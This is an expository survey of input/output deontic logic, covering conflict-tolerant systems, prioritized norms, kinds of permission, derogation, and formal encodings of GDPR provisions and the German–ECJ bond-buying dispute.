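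Given these assumptions, no operation satisfies the non-explosion condition, AND and WO together. The proof uses the code {(⊤,p), (⊤,¬p)}, with ⊤ as the only fact, and a basic sentence q unrelated to p. Factual detachment puts both p and ¬p in the output. AND adds p∧¬p, and WO then adds q. The facts don't rule out q, so q is an open obligation, and the non-explosion condition requires some part M of the code to yield q while keeping its output consistent. M can't be the whole code, because that output contains both p and ¬p. The part {(⊤,p)} yields at most Cn(p), and {(⊤,¬p)} yields at most Cn(¬p), neither of which contains q. The empty code yields at most the logical truths. No such M exists, so the operation fails the condition.

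This proof uses AND only to get q into the output. Restricted conjunction also does that, by the argument about the barn, so the result applies to van Fraassen's proposal too.

The other result replaces AND with factual monotony, the principle that adding facts never removes an obligation, or out(G,A) ⊆ out(G, A∪B). No operation satisfies the non-explosion condition, factual monotony and WO together. The counterexample uses the code {(⊤,¬k)}, which contains only the ban on killing. By factual detachment, ¬k is in the output for ⊤, and by WO so is ¬k∨g, "Smith doesn't kill Jones or he acts gently". By factual monotony, both are still in the output after we add the fact k. Now ¬k∨g is an open obligation, since Smith can still be gentle, but no part of the code yields it without contradicting k, so the non-explosion condition fails. The ban's output contains ¬k, and the empty code yields at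 most Cn(k), which doesn't contain ¬k∨g.

This counts as explosion because g could be any sentence, even though the code has only one norm and the output needn't contain anything strange. If g is "Smith whistles", then once Smith has killed Jones, he can satisfy "either don't kill or whistle" only by whistling, so the ban on killing seems to have produced a duty to whistle.

A defender of WO can reply that "don't kill or whistle" is only a weaker statement of the ban. It becomes a duty to whistle only when combined with the fact of the killing, a step that input/output logic without throughput doesn't allow. This defender could accept a milder condition, under which out(M,A) has to be consistent in itself but not with the facts. The first result, against combining AND with WO, still holds under that condition, but the second, against combining WO with factual monotony, does not. For example,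 an operation that collects the consequences of each applicable head separately satisfies WO and factual monotony, and it also satisfies the milder condition if no head is contradictory. So only the second result depends on how seriously one takes the duty to whistle.

### Giving up weakening

Both results involve WO, so an operation without it can keep both AND and factual monotony. Parent and van der Torre developed such systems in *Sing and Dance!*, building on work by Stolpe. Their counterpart of simple-minded output has this definition:

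x ∈ out(G,A) if and only if there is a finite M ⊆ G such that at least one norm in M applies, and x is equivalent to the conjunction of the heads of all the norms in M that apply.

A norm applies, as before, if its body follows from A. The matching rules are SI, AND and EQ, which replaces a head with a logically equivalent sentence. The pair (⊤,⊤) is no longer assumed automatically, so the output is empty if no norm applies. This removes the odd result that even an empty code makes logical truths obligatory. Parent and van der Torre agree here with von Wright, who thought that requiring someone to make a logical truth true prescribes nothing.

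For the commandments {(⊤, f∨m), (⊤, ¬m)}, the definition allows three choices of M, so the output, up to equivalence, is f∨m, ¬m and f∧¬m. You ought to honour your father and not your mother, but there is no separate duty to honour your father. In the direct conflict, the output is m, ¬m and m∧¬m, so no duty concerning the barn follows.

If Smith kills Jones, the output is ¬k, k∧g and their contradictory conjunction. This resembles the dilemma about the mother, but we can distinguish the two cases by removing the obligations that the facts have already violated. Only k∧g then remains for Smith, so he ought to kill gently, whereas both m and ¬m remain in the conflict about the mother.

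This operation meets the non-explosion condition. Suppose x is an open obligation, and let M contain just the applicable norms whose heads make up x. Everything M yields is a conjunction of some of these heads, so it follows from x. Since x is consistent with the facts, the whole output of M is too.

The drawback is that "do x and y" no longer yields "do x". The paper's title comes from Lou Goble's defence of this result. The guests at a party for Gene ought to sing and dance, because Gene loves the two together but can't stand either alone. Fred only dances, so Gene throws a tantrum and the party is ruined. If "sing and dance" implied a duty to dance, Fred would have fulfilled one of his duties, although doing nothing would have been better. Van der Torre and Tan give an example in favour of the inference. Suppose a norm requires Smith to drive on the right and not kill Jones. Surely Smith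 ought not to kill Jones, even if he has already drifted into the left lane.

These examples differ in whether the two requirements have value separately, which the form of the norm doesn't show. Writing two norms for Smith would restore his separate duties, but this wouldn't work for the commandments, where the duty to honour your father follows from two norms together and is not part of either. The loss is small for someone who intends to comply, since anyone who honours their father and not their mother honours their father. It matters more to someone who wants to know which duties a person has fulfilled.

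Dropping weakening also blocks some reasoning by cases. Suppose plants from Peru need a health certificate, while a single norm requires plants from Chile to have a certificate and be fumigated. If a crate comes from one country or the other, Out2 requires a certificate. The version without weakening requires nothing, because "certificate" and "certificate and fumigation" are different requirements and neither appears in every case.

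### Checking for consistency

Later systems also restrict AND. Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre survey sixteen systems in *Permissive and regulative norms in deontic logic*, eight of which have a consistency check built into the rules. The simplest of these eight has the rules SI, EQ and a restricted AND that derives (a, x∧y) from (a,x) and (a,y) only if a∧x∧y is consistent. In the matching definition, x must be equivalent to the conjunction of the heads of some applicable norms and consistent with the bodies of those norms.

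The check removes the contradictory conjunctions from both examples, as well as the pragmatic oddity. Someone who breaks a promise still ought to keep it and ought to apologise, but has no combined duty to do both. Likewise, someone who owes a tax and a fine ought to pay each, but has no combined duty to pay both.

The check compares a requirement only with the conditions of the norms behind it, not with all the facts. Suppose you have unconditional duties to attend a dinner and a concert, and then learn that they are at the same time. The system still yields a duty to attend both, because restricted conjunction combines the two duties before the clash is added to the facts, and SI carries the combined duty over to the new situation. One may want to block this duty because nobody can fulfil it, or keep it because it makes the dilemma explicit.

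If WO is put back, the check doesn't prevent explosion. Olszewski and colleagues list four systems that combine WO with the check, and all four make everything obligatory when norms conflict. This is why nobody had worked out definitions to match the rules for three of them. The other four systems avoid explosion only because they lack WO.

Their paper fixes the problem with the crate by replacing OR with a more general rule, from (a,x) and (b,y) to (a∨b, x∨y). For example, if you ought not to drive in snow and ought to drive carefully in rain, then when it snows or rains you ought either not to drive or to drive carefully. For the crate, the rule yields "a certificate, or a certificate and fumigation", which is equivalent to "a certificate".

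### Weakening last

Van der Torre and Tan had kept WO by restricting the order of the steps. The first phase of a derivation allows restricted versions of AND and SI, and the second allows only WO. So one may combine duties and then weaken the result, but may not combine or strengthen a duty after weakening it.

This separates van Fraassen's good derivation from the bad one. The derivation of the duty to honour your father combines the two commandments first and weakens only at the end, so it survives. The derivation of the duty to burn down the barn has to weaken in the middle, so it is blocked. This also resolves Forrester's puzzle, because its second derivation strengthens the duty not to kill gently, which was itself obtained by weakening.

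The drawback is that conclusions can't serve as premises. In a direct conflict, "honour your mother or burn down the barn" and "do not honour your mother" are both conclusions, but one may not combine them. A judge who receives these two duties without their derivations can't tell whether he may combine them. Because the first phase allows only restricted SI, the ban on killing also disappears once Smith has killed, along with any record that he violated it.

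Constrained output cuts the norms back to "just below the point of excess" (*Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)*, 2026). It produces the same answers and also gives up factual monotony.

### Giving up conjunction

*Discursive Input/Output Logic* (Farjami, 2020) keeps SI and WO and gives up AND. The idea goes back to the logician Stanisław Jaśkowski, who studied discussions in which each statement expresses the opinion of one participant. If one participant thinks it will rain and another thinks it won't, nobody holds the contradictory view that it will and won't.

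Farjami replaces Cn with a weaker operation, Up. A sentence is in Up(A) if it follows from some single member of A. The counterpart of simple-minded output is

out(G,A) = Up(G(Up(A))).

In a direct conflict, the output contains whatever follows from m and whatever follows from ¬m, but not their conjunction, so there is no explosion. But the two original commandments can't be combined either, and no form of the duty to honour your father remains. In Smith's case, WO derives "kill" from "kill gently", so the output contains both a duty to kill Jones and a duty not to. Forrester first presented his puzzle this way.

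The facts don't combine either, so if the input lists "you are travelling by metro" and "you have a dog" as two statements, a norm for people who travel by metro with a dog doesn't apply. Since the operation satisfies both factual monotony and WO, the second impossibility result still rules out the full non-explosion condition. For example, the ban on killing still yields "either don't kill or whistle" after the killing.

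Olszewski and colleagues object that without a way to combine obligations, there is very little left for logic to do. But Farjami proposes these operations for permissions, and adds AND back for obligations. He shows that one can always postpone AND to the end of a derivation. This reverses van der Torre and Tan's order, and it doesn't prevent explosion, because one can weaken m to m∨q and ¬m to ¬m∨q, and then combine them to get q.

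The table compares the approaches. The last two rows also contain everything that follows from any single obligation listed.

| What the system gives up | "Father or mother" and "not mother" | "Mother" and "not mother" | Smith kills Jones |
|---|---|---|---|
| WO | f∧¬m, but not f | m, ¬m and m∧¬m | ¬k, k∧g and a contradiction |
| WO and unrestricted AND | f∧¬m, but not f | m and ¬m | ¬k and k∧g |
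| AND and SI after WO | f∧¬m, and so f | m and ¬m | k∧g |
| AND | neither f∧¬m nor f | m and ¬m | ¬k and k∧g, and so k |

For a legal code that has to record violations, the second row seems the best compromise. It keeps the ban that Smith has broken, doesn't wrongly classify his situation as a dilemma, and loses only parts of duties, which drafters can often restore by writing separate norms. Someone who mainly wants advice on what to do next may prefer the third row.

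### Where rankings come from

These systems stop a conflict from spreading but don't settle it, so you still don't know whether to honour your mother. Settling it requires a reason to prefer one norm to the other. Pigozzi and van der Torre (2018), in *Arguing About Constitutive and Regulative Norms*, mention the authority behind a norm, when it was enacted and how specific it is. These criteria can favour different norms. In their example, a university requires applicants to send a certified copy of their passport, but Chinese law forbids Chinese citizens to make one. The state presumably has more authority, but the university's rule may be newer.

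A more specific norm is not always an exception to a general one. You ought not to eat with your fingers, but if you are served asparagus, you ought to. The asparagus norm has the narrower condition and is naturally treated as an exception. Forrester's norm, that if you kill, you ought to kill gently, also has a narrower condition than the ban on killing, but treating it as an exception would lift the ban for anyone who killed.

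Parent and van der Torre use a further test to separate exceptions from violations. A specific norm overrides a general one only if the general one could still be fulfilled under the specific condition. You can be served asparagus and still not use your fingers, so this is an exception. Smith can't kill Jones and also not kill him, so this is a violation. The cottage beside the cliff could do without a fence, so the norm requiring one is, as expected, an exception to the general ban.

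Overriding a norm doesn't necessarily cancel it for good. You ought not to take a child's bicycle, but if a neighbour collapses and the nearest phone is a block away, you ought to take the bicycle to go and call for help. If you take it for a pleasure ride instead, the original ban seems to apply again.

It is less clear whether one may create a conflict on purpose. Parent and van der Torre imagine a woman who has promised to attend a birthday party but doesn't want to. She leaves her coffee machine on so that she has to go home during the party to prevent a disaster. They discuss a rule that forbids creating such conflicts. It gives the right result here, but applied to table manners it would forbid serving asparagus.

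Even a complete ranking of norms doesn't always settle which set of norms to obey. Suppose the most important norm requires p∧q, the next requires ¬p, and the least important requires ¬q. One can obey either the first norm or the other two. If the ranking reflects military rank, the first norm should take priority, because two lieutenants don't outrank a general. If it reflects how much harm each violation does, two smaller harms may outweigh a larger one.

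### A priest, a bishop and a cardinal

Rankings become harder to apply when obeying one norm triggers another. In Horty's puzzle about the heating and the window, suppose a priest orders you to turn on the heating, a bishop orders you to open the window, and a cardinal orders you not to open the window if the heating is on. With h for the heating being on and o for the window being open, the norms, from lowest rank to highest, are (⊤,h), (⊤,o) and (h,¬o). Parent and van der Torre describe three readings:

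| Reading | What you ought to do | Whose order you break |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | heating on, window open | the cardinal's |
| Last link | heating on, window shut | the bishop's |
| Weakest link | window open | the priest's, if you leave the heating off |

*Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation* (Liao, Oren and colleagues, 2017) gives a procedure for each outcome. It uses a version of the example with army officers, in which the orders about the window are reversed.

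The greedy procedure repeatedly applies the highest-ranked norm whose condition is a fact or an obligation already derived, skipping any norm whose head would create a contradiction. The cardinal's order doesn't apply at first because nothing requires heating. The procedure therefore applies the bishop's order, which requires the window to be open, and then the priest's, which requires the heating to be on. Only then does the cardinal's order apply, and the procedure skips it, although it ranks highest, because it contradicts the obligations already derived.

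The last-link reading compares chains of norms by the rank of their final norm. The chain for shutting the window ends with the cardinal's order, which outranks the bishop's. The objection is that the cardinal's order applies only because of the priest's, so obeying the priest, who ranks below the bishop, defeats the bishop's order.

The procedure behind the third outcome goes down the ranking and keeps each norm that can be obeyed together with those already kept. Here it drops the priest's order and applies the cardinal's and the bishop's. Since only the lowest-ranked order is dropped, this is the best plan for someone who wants to avoid serious violations. However, the output contains no duty to leave the heating off, so someone who follows it and turns on the heating for comfort will break the cardinal's order.

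The name "weakest link" is confusing because Parent and van der Torre use it for this third outcome, while Liao and colleagues use it for ranking a chain by its lowest-ranked norm. On Liao and colleagues' definition, the chain for shutting the window ranks only as high as the priest's order, so it loses to the bishop's order, which gives the greedy outcome. They prove that their definition always gives the greedy outcome when no two norms have the same rank.

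Once the heating is on, all three procedures give the same result: the window ought to stay shut, because the cardinal's order applies from the start. They differ only in whether they treat a duty to turn on the heating as if somebody had already fulfilled it. Supporters and critics of chaining disagree about the same question.

### The same pattern in medicine and statistics

Parent's chemotherapy example suggests that the right procedure also depends on what the rules are for. Let e stand for having the data needed to plan a cancer treatment, c for giving chemotherapy and s for using a drug to keep the patient's white blood cell count safe. The norms, from lowest rank to highest, are (e,¬c), (e,c) and (c,s). Normally, doctors ought to give both the chemotherapy and the drug.

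If the drug can't keep the cell count safe, the facts are e and ¬s. The norm for chemotherapy still outranks the norm against it, but giving chemotherapy would trigger the most important norm, which the doctors know they can't fulfil. They can avoid breaking it only by withholding chemotherapy, and Parent and van der Torre report that practitioners do this.

The same pattern can also represent statistical generalisations, with the ranks standing for reliability. Let e now mean that someone is a student, c that they are an adult and s that they have a job. Students are usually adults, adults even more reliably have jobs, and a weaker rule suggests that students aren't adults. If we learn that a particular student has no job, the student is probably an adult without a job, and it would be silly to conclude that they are a child.

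The procedure that keeps as many important norms as possible gives the doctors' answer, ¬c. It keeps (c,s) and drops (e,c), because the two can't both be obeyed when s is false. The greedy and last-link procedures give c, which is right for the student and wrong for the patient. Doctors can choose whether to give chemotherapy, and so whether the norm about the drug applies, but nobody chooses whether a student is an adult. An adult without a job is an exception to a generalisation, not a violation that anyone has to avoid.

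## What does it mean for a code to permit something?

Codes permit things as well as requiring them, and "permitted" has more than one meaning. Parking in a street may be permitted because no rule forbids it, or because the council has expressly allowed residents to park there. The difference may not matter to a driver who only wants to avoid a fine, but it matters if the council considers a parking ban, because the ban would contradict any express permission it had given.

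The weaker meaning is negative permission: whatever the code doesn't forbid. For any of the four output operations,

(a,x) ∈ negperm(G) if and only if (a,¬x) ∉ out(G).

As Stolpe notes in *Norm-system revision* (2010), criminal law has the same idea in the maxim that there is no crime without a law.

Positive permission is based on what a code expressly allows. Let P be the set of explicit permissions, written as pairs like the norms in G, so that (a,x) in P means "if a, then x is permitted". It is difficult to decide which further permissions follow from these. Makinson and van der Torre (2003), in *Permission from an Input/Output Perspective*, give two answers, static and dynamic permission, which they also call "forward" and "backward" permission.

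Static permission treats one explicit permission as if it were an obligation, adds it to the code, and looks at the output:

(a,x) ∈ statperm(P,G) if and only if (a,x) ∈ out(G∪Q) for some Q ⊆ P with at most one member.

Dynamic permission tests a prohibition that isn't yet in the code:

(a,x) ∈ dynperm(P,G) if and only if (c,¬z) ∈ out(G∪{(a,¬x)}) for some (c,z) ∈ statperm(P,G) with c consistent.

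A code dynamically permits x given a if banning x given a would commit the code to forbidding something in a possible situation where the code statically permits it. Makinson and van der Torre also call this "prohibition immunity".

In an example from Hansen and van der Torre, children must do their homework, and if they do it, they may watch television. With h for doing homework and w for watching television, G = {(⊤,h)} and P = {(h,w)}. Under out1, the results are as follows.

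| Act and situation | Negative | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television after homework (h,w) | yes | yes | yes |
| Television, with nothing known about homework (⊤,w) | yes | no | yes |
| Television without homework (¬h,w) | yes | no | no |
| Skipping homework (⊤,¬h) | no | no | no |

The code requires only homework, so television is negatively permitted even for children who haven't done any. Static permission is stricter. It treats (h,w) as an obligation, which puts w in the output only when h is a fact, so television is permitted only for children who have done their homework.

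For dynamic permission, suppose the parents consider banning television altogether by adding (⊤,¬w). SI turns this into (h,¬w), which forbids television after homework and so contradicts what they have allowed. Television in general is therefore immune from prohibition. The parents can still add a narrower ban for children who haven't done their homework, (¬h,¬w), because it never applies to a child who has.

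Static permission suits citizens who want to know whether they may do something now, and judges who assess it afterwards. Dynamic permission suits legislators, who need to know which new prohibitions would clash with permissions already granted. When nobody knows whether the homework is done, the two give different but sensible answers about television. The child can't yet claim static permission to watch, but watching is dynamically permitted because the parents can't impose a total ban.

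According to Makinson and van der Torre, static and dynamic permission differ only when norms have conditions. Without conditions, x is dynamically permitted if the obligations and a ban on x together imply ¬z, for some permitted z. This is equivalent to the static test, which is whether the obligations and z together imply x. With conditional norms, the two tests can give different results because the pairs don't contrapose.

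### Specific and general situations

Static permission satisfies SI, so anything permitted in a general situation is also permitted in a more specific one. If children may watch television after homework, they may watch it after homework on a rainy day.

Negative permission passes the other way, from the specific case to the general one. If the code doesn't forbid television on school nights, it doesn't forbid television in general, since SI would extend a general ban to school nights. Dynamic permission passes in the same direction. If banning television on school nights would contradict an explicit permission, so would banning it every night, because that ban would include school nights.

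Inferring a general permission from a specific one looks wrong in ordinary speech. Ambulance drivers may go through red lights, but it doesn't follow that everyone may. On the dynamic reading, the inference means only that a ban for everyone would also apply to ambulance drivers. Even so, legislatures often enact a general ban and then list exceptions, and the definitions handle this badly, as we will see.

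### One permission at a time

In the definition of static permission, Q can contain at most one explicit permission. Suppose Alice may drink and may drive. If both permissions could be used together, AND would allow her to drink and drive. If someone may open a window and may also close it, using both permissions at once would produce a contradiction, and by WO everything would be permitted.

A permission can still combine with any number of obligations. If Alice may drink but must not both drink and drive, then she may drink and not drive. In the same way, each rule for obligations becomes a rule for static permission in which one premise and the conclusion are permissions and the other premises stay obligations. For example, AND becomes the rule that if x is permitted and y is obligatory, then doing both is permitted.

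Jörg Hansen thinks the restriction to one permission goes too far. As Olszewski and colleagues report, he would let permissions combine as long as they are jointly consistent, so that someone who may drink and may take a taxi may do both. But drinking and driving are also logically consistent, so his proposal would permit that combination too unless the code contains a rule against it. The restriction is safer for a code with gaps, but it fails to grant some harmless combinations.

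### Each operation has its own permissions

All three definitions use out, so every output operation has its own permissions. Olszewski and colleagues prove that when one operation yields at least as many obligations as another, it also yields at least as many static permissions but no more negative ones. In the cottage regulations about ID cards, out1 yields no obligation to have a card when there are no facts, so going without one is negatively permitted. Under out2, which reasons by cases, a card is obligatory, so going without one is no longer negatively permitted. Dynamic permissions increase with the strength of the operation, as static ones do, because a stronger operation yields more static permissions that a new ban could contradict and more ways for the ban to contradict them.

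The homework example is a reason to be careful with chaining. Under out3, the obligation (⊤,h) and the permission (h,w) give, by CT, the permission (⊤,w), which no longer depends on the homework. SI then gives (¬h,w), so children who refuse to do their homework may watch television. Their parents can't forbid it, since a ban would contradict this static permission. Broome's example of the hearty meals has the same structure.

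For codes with broken or conflicting norms, Hansen and van der Torre suggest replacing out in the definitions with one of the readings of constrained output. Suppose one norm requires you to honour your mother and another forbids it. The bold reading makes both honouring her and not honouring her obligatory, so neither is negatively permitted. The cautious reading makes neither obligatory, so both are negatively permitted. A technical choice about how to combine outputs therefore determines whether someone facing the dilemma does wrong whatever they do or is free to choose.

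The underlying logic can vary too. *Obligations and permissions on selfextensional logics* (2024) extends negative, static and dynamic permission to a broad class of logics that includes classical and intuitionistic logic. *Obligations and permissions, algebraically* (2024) adds a dual of negative permission. Two things are related by negative permission if both can be the case without a violation, and by its dual if both can fail to be the case without one. Under the metro code, for instance, you break no rule if you neither travel nor hold a ticket. In classical logic, the dual is just negative permission applied to the negated statements, but in weaker logics it can be a separate notion.

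### Systems with a consistency check

Permissions give further reasons for restricting WO and AND, as some systems do to contain conflicts. Olszewski and colleagues adapt a medical example from Fred Feldman, in which a patient may take two medicines together, but one is unsafe without the other. WO would turn permission to take both into permission to take the unsafe one alone.

Their argument for a consistency check concerns a citizen of both Luxembourg and Poland. Luxembourg requires its citizens to vote in European elections, Poland only allows it, and nobody may vote twice. Unrestricted AND would combine the duty to vote as a Luxembourger with the permission to vote as a Pole, and so permit two votes. A consistency check prevents this and also blocks a permissive version of the pragmatic oddity. If you ought to keep a promise, and may explain yourself if you don't, it shouldn't follow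 that you may keep the promise and explain why you broke it.

A harder question is whether the derivation rules for static permission capture the whole definition. Makinson and van der Torre studied permission for the four original operations. Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre extended the analysis to two systems with a consistency check in 2021, and to all sixteen systems in their survey in 2023. The rules are always sound, and they are complete if every derivation can be rewritten to use each norm only once. This condition matters because the definition allows only one explicit permission but doesn't limit how often a derivation uses it. If a derivation uses the same permission in two branches, each branch ends in a permission, and the rules can't join two permissions.

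Olszewski and colleagues prove completeness for seven systems: out1, out2 and out3, the versions of out1 and out3 without WO, and those two versions with a consistency check added. Reasoning by cases is harder to handle without WO. Suppose doctors may give drugs x and y for an infection. Patients under 18 must get x and z, and patients over 65 must get y and z. A patient with the infection is in one of these age groups, but the record doesn't show which. In either case, the permission and the requirement together cover all three drugs, so by the definition the doctors may give all three. But the derivation has to use the permission once for each age group. With WO, one could reduce both requirements to z, combine the cases, and use the permission only once. Without WO, this isn't possible, and they doubt there is another way to do it, though a different set of rules might still work for these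 systems.

They don't prove completeness for negative permission, which depends on the absence of a derivation. The 2003 methods for dynamic permission don't work when there is a consistency check, so finding rules for that case remains an open problem.

### Coherence between obligations and permissions

A code can permit something that it also forbids. To check for such conflicts, Olszewski and colleagues adapt a test from Makinson and van der Torre, who call a set of obligations G and a set of permissions P cross-coherent if no consistent situation makes one thing obligatory while statically permitting something incompatible with it. As von Wright proposed, each permission has to be consistent with the obligations but not with the other permissions, so a code can contain both a permission to open the window and a permission to close it.

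In a cross-coherent code, whatever is obligatory is statically permitted. In any consistent situation, whatever such a code statically permits is also dynamically permitted, and whatever it dynamically permits is also negatively permitted. For the original operations, Makinson and van der Torre also proved that, conversely, a code is cross-coherent if its static permissions are always negative permissions in consistent situations.

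The converse fails for systems with a consistency check and no WO. Suppose pupils must wear a uniform, but the code explicitly permits them to wear jeans without a uniform. These norms clash. Yet without WO, the duty to wear a uniform doesn't yield the weaker duty "wear a uniform or don't wear jeans", so the code doesn't forbid wearing jeans without a uniform. Negative permission is therefore a poor test for clashes in such systems.

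Olszewski and colleagues also distinguish several weaker kinds of coherence, which differ in the situations one checks. Suppose pupils must wear a uniform in class, and may go without one on their birthday. These norms clash only when we know both that a pupil is in class and that it is their birthday. A drafter who checks only the situations named in individual norms will miss the clash. Checking all consistent situations finds it, but this may be too strict for a code whose conditions never occur together in practice. Learning more facts never restores coherence under the original definitions of obligation and static permission.

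### Exceptions and derogation

Explicit permissions are often exceptions to general bans. The Norwegian personal information act, for example, allows processing personal information only if the person concerned consents or one of several other conditions holds. Let p stand for processing the information and c for consent. The ban is then G = {(⊤,¬p)}, and the permission given consent is P = {(c,p)}.

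An ordinary ban with an exception for people who have consented isn't cross-coherent. SI extends the ban to those people, giving (c,¬p), which contradicts the permission. Because this contradiction exists before anyone adds a new prohibition, every proposed ban fails the dynamic test. Everything then becomes dynamically permitted, and a legislature that had granted one such exception could never ban anything else.

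Olszewski and colleagues suggest letting permissions override obligations. On their definition, x is obligatory with exceptions if x is in the output and ¬x isn't statically permitted. If parking is forbidden except at weekends, the ban applies on Monday and lapses on Saturday. The definition doesn't work with WO, however. Under out1, the ban and the weekend permission together imply everything, so everything is permitted at weekends and an unrelated duty to keep the fire exit clear also lapses. Without WO, that duty survives, but so does the combined duty not to park and to keep the exit clear, because the code doesn't permit its negation. Olszewski and colleagues leave a fuller study of the idea for later.

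Stolpe's solution changes the code itself. In law, derogation means partly repealing a rule by limiting its scope. Stolpe uses the word for an operation that removes a derived norm from the output of a code, along with enough other norms to stop it from being derived again. Write out(G) − (a,y) for what is left after removing (a,y). Then (a,x) is an exemption if the code forbids x given a, but the prohibition disappears when the code makes room for some explicit permission with the same condition:

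(a,¬x) ∈ out(G), but (a,¬x) ∉ out(G) − (a,¬d) for some (a,d) ∈ P.

For the personal information act, the operation removes (c,¬p), the ban on processing with consent. It also has to remove the unconditional ban, because (c,¬p) would otherwise follow from it by SI. It keeps (¬c,¬p), the ban on processing without consent, because that norm isn't used to derive (c,¬p). So processing with consent is an exemption.

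Alf Ross held that permissive norms only mark exceptions to obligations. Stolpe disagrees, because constitutional rights usually rule out future bans rather than override existing ones. He calls the permissions these rights create antithetic: (a,x) is antithetically permitted if, for some explicit permission (a,d), the code requires, given a, that d not occur without x. For example, suppose a code explicitly permits demonstrations and requires anyone who holds one to notify the police. Notifying the police is then antithetically permitted, since a ban on it would in effect forbid demonstrations. It isn't an exemption, because the code doesn't ban it. Stolpe proves that an act is antithetically permitted exactly when it would become an exemption if a ban on it were added to the code.

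A review of Stolpe's *A theory of permission based on the notion of derogation* (2010) describes exemptions and antithetic permissions as replacements for static and dynamic permission. These replacements also avoid the disputed step from specific to general situations. Under Stolpe's account, the parents in the homework example can ban television altogether, which they can't do under Makinson and van der Torre's definition. Watching television after homework then becomes an exemption from the ban. Stolpe's account fits statutes better, since legislatures routinely combine general bans with exceptions. Dynamic permission fits a constitutional court that strikes down an overly broad law instead of reading an exception into it.

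Stolpe's account can remove unrelated duties. Its definitions use full meet contraction, which keeps only what belongs to every maximal part of the output that no longer yields the unwanted norm. Suppose the code also requires data to be kept secure, written s. One of these maximal parts contains (c, s→¬p), which follows from the ban on processing. It can't also contain (c, s), because the two together would yield (c, ¬p). The duty of security therefore disappears when there is consent, and careless storage becomes an exemption too. Stolpe acknowledges that the operation is "very strong". A later version rewrites the code to separate unrelated requirements, then lets a permission remove only the norms relevant to it.

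## How are statutes and court cases put into these logics?

Besides duties and permissions, statutes contain many articles that define terms or specify, for example, when a sale is complete. Duties elsewhere in the statute depend on these articles. Laws also refer to particular people and times, make exceptions, and use words such as "reasonable" that courts interpret differently. People who encode law in input/output logic have mostly chosen out3, which reuses outputs as inputs but doesn't reason by cases, and have added other formal tools to it.

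### Norms that define things

The philosopher John Searle distinguished regulative norms, which impose duties or grant permissions, from constitutive norms, which state what counts as what. For example, the constitutive norm "a signed contract counts as ownership" turns a brute fact, a signature on paper, into an institutional fact, somebody's ownership of a house. Boella and van der Torre use this distinction to model a legal system as several connected input/output operations.

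Robaldo, Bartolini and colleagues, in *Formalizing GDPR provisions in reified I/O logic*, adopt a simple version with two stages, which Sun and van der Torre proposed in 2014. Write K for the constitutive norms and keep G for the regulative ones. The facts go through K first, and the result becomes the input to G. With the standard operations, the obligations are

out3(G, out3⁺(K,A)).

Let s mean that you have signed the contract of sale for a house, and w that you own the house. K contains (s,w). G contains (w,t), which requires owners to pay property tax, and (s,r), which requires anyone who has signed such a contract to register the sale. If s is the only fact, K yields s and w, and G then requires you to pay the tax and register the sale.

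The stages need different operations because of the identity rule ID, which returns facts as outputs. Without ID, K would pass on the ownership but not the signature, and the duty to register would disappear. But if G also had ID, you would have a duty to own the house and to have signed the contract. Putting all three norms into one code under out3 would also wrongly produce a duty to own the house.

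ID oddly turns every brute fact, even the colour of the house, into an institutional one. Someone who wants K to yield only legal categories can drop ID and pass the original facts to G along with K's output. The duties stay the same, because out3⁺(K,A) equals Cn(A ∪ out3(K,A)).

Robaldo and colleagues also follow Parent and van der Torre in replacing CT and WO with ACT and output equivalence, because of the example about hearty meals. They reject OR, the rule for reasoning by cases, based on their own example. Suppose killing a dog and robbing a bank each carry two years in prison, and John has done one of the two, but nobody can find out which. Under OR, John would go to prison, but they hold that a legal obligation applies only when there is concrete evidence of what he did. This is a good reason to avoid OR in criminal law, but a weaker one in the example of the crate of plants with the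 smudged label.

However, *The DAPRECO knowledge base* (Robaldo, Bartolini and Lenzini, 2020) describes constitutive norms as ordinary implications, which allow reasoning by cases. Suppose consent and a contract each count as making the use of someone's data lawful, and a company can show that it had one or the other, but not which. It follows under ordinary implications that the use is lawful, but this does not follow under out3⁺. An encoder who rejects OR for reasons of evidence should therefore not treat K as a set of implications.

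### The bond-buying case

*A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* applies out3 to a dispute between two courts. A complaint about the European Central Bank's bond purchases reached the German Federal Constitutional Court, which asked the European Court of Justice (ECJ) for a preliminary ruling. In such a ruling the ECJ may interpret European law but not apply it to the case. The ECJ found the purchases compatible with the treaties. In May 2020 the German court refused to follow the ruling, objecting that the ECJ had not assessed adequacy, which requires examining the concrete case. It considered the ruling methodologically unsound and therefore *ultra vires*, beyond the ECJ's powers.

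The encoding takes these statements as facts:

- The ECJ makes either an abstract or a concrete assessment, but not both.
- Interpreting law involves an abstract assessment, and applying it involves a concrete one.
- An assessment of adequacy is not abstract.
- If the ECJ's work is unsound, the ECJ acts *ultra vires*.
- The case is a preliminary ruling on the bond purchases.
- The ECJ assessed proportionality but not adequacy.

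The code has nine norms:

1. If the ECJ acts *ultra vires*, the German court ought not to follow it.
2. The German court ought to follow the ECJ.
3. In a preliminary ruling, the ECJ ought to interpret law.
4. In a preliminary ruling, the ECJ ought not to apply law.
5. In a preliminary ruling, the ECJ ought to assess proportionality.
6. A preliminary ruling with an assessment of adequacy is sound.
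7. The bond ruling, without an assessment of adequacy, is unsound.
8. The bond ruling, without an assessment of adequacy, is sound.
9. A preliminary ruling with an assessment of adequacy is sound.

Norm 7 represents the German court's view and norm 8 the ECJ's. Norm 9 repeats norm 6 because both courts accept it.

Without constraints, norms 7 and 8 contradict each other and out3 makes everything obligatory. The encoding therefore uses constrained output, with the facts as constraints. The maxfamily contains three parts of the code:

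| Norms set aside | The ECJ's ruling | The German court |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | sound | ought to follow it |
| 1 and 8 | unsound | ought to follow it |
| 2 and 8 | unsound | ought not to follow it |

All three parts require the ECJ to interpret law without applying it, and to assess proportionality. The cautious reading keeps these duties and adds only that if the ruling is sound, the German court ought to follow it. It doesn't settle whether the ruling is sound or what the court should do.

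Ranking the norms gives more definite answers. If norm 1 outranks norm 2 because it is more specific, the second row of the table is eliminated, and the German court ought to follow the ruling if and only if it is sound. If the German court's view of soundness also outranks the ECJ's, the ruling is unsound and the German court ought not to follow it. Reversing the ranking of the two views reverses both conclusions. The paper leaves the ranking to the user, so the logic shows what each position implies but not which court was right.

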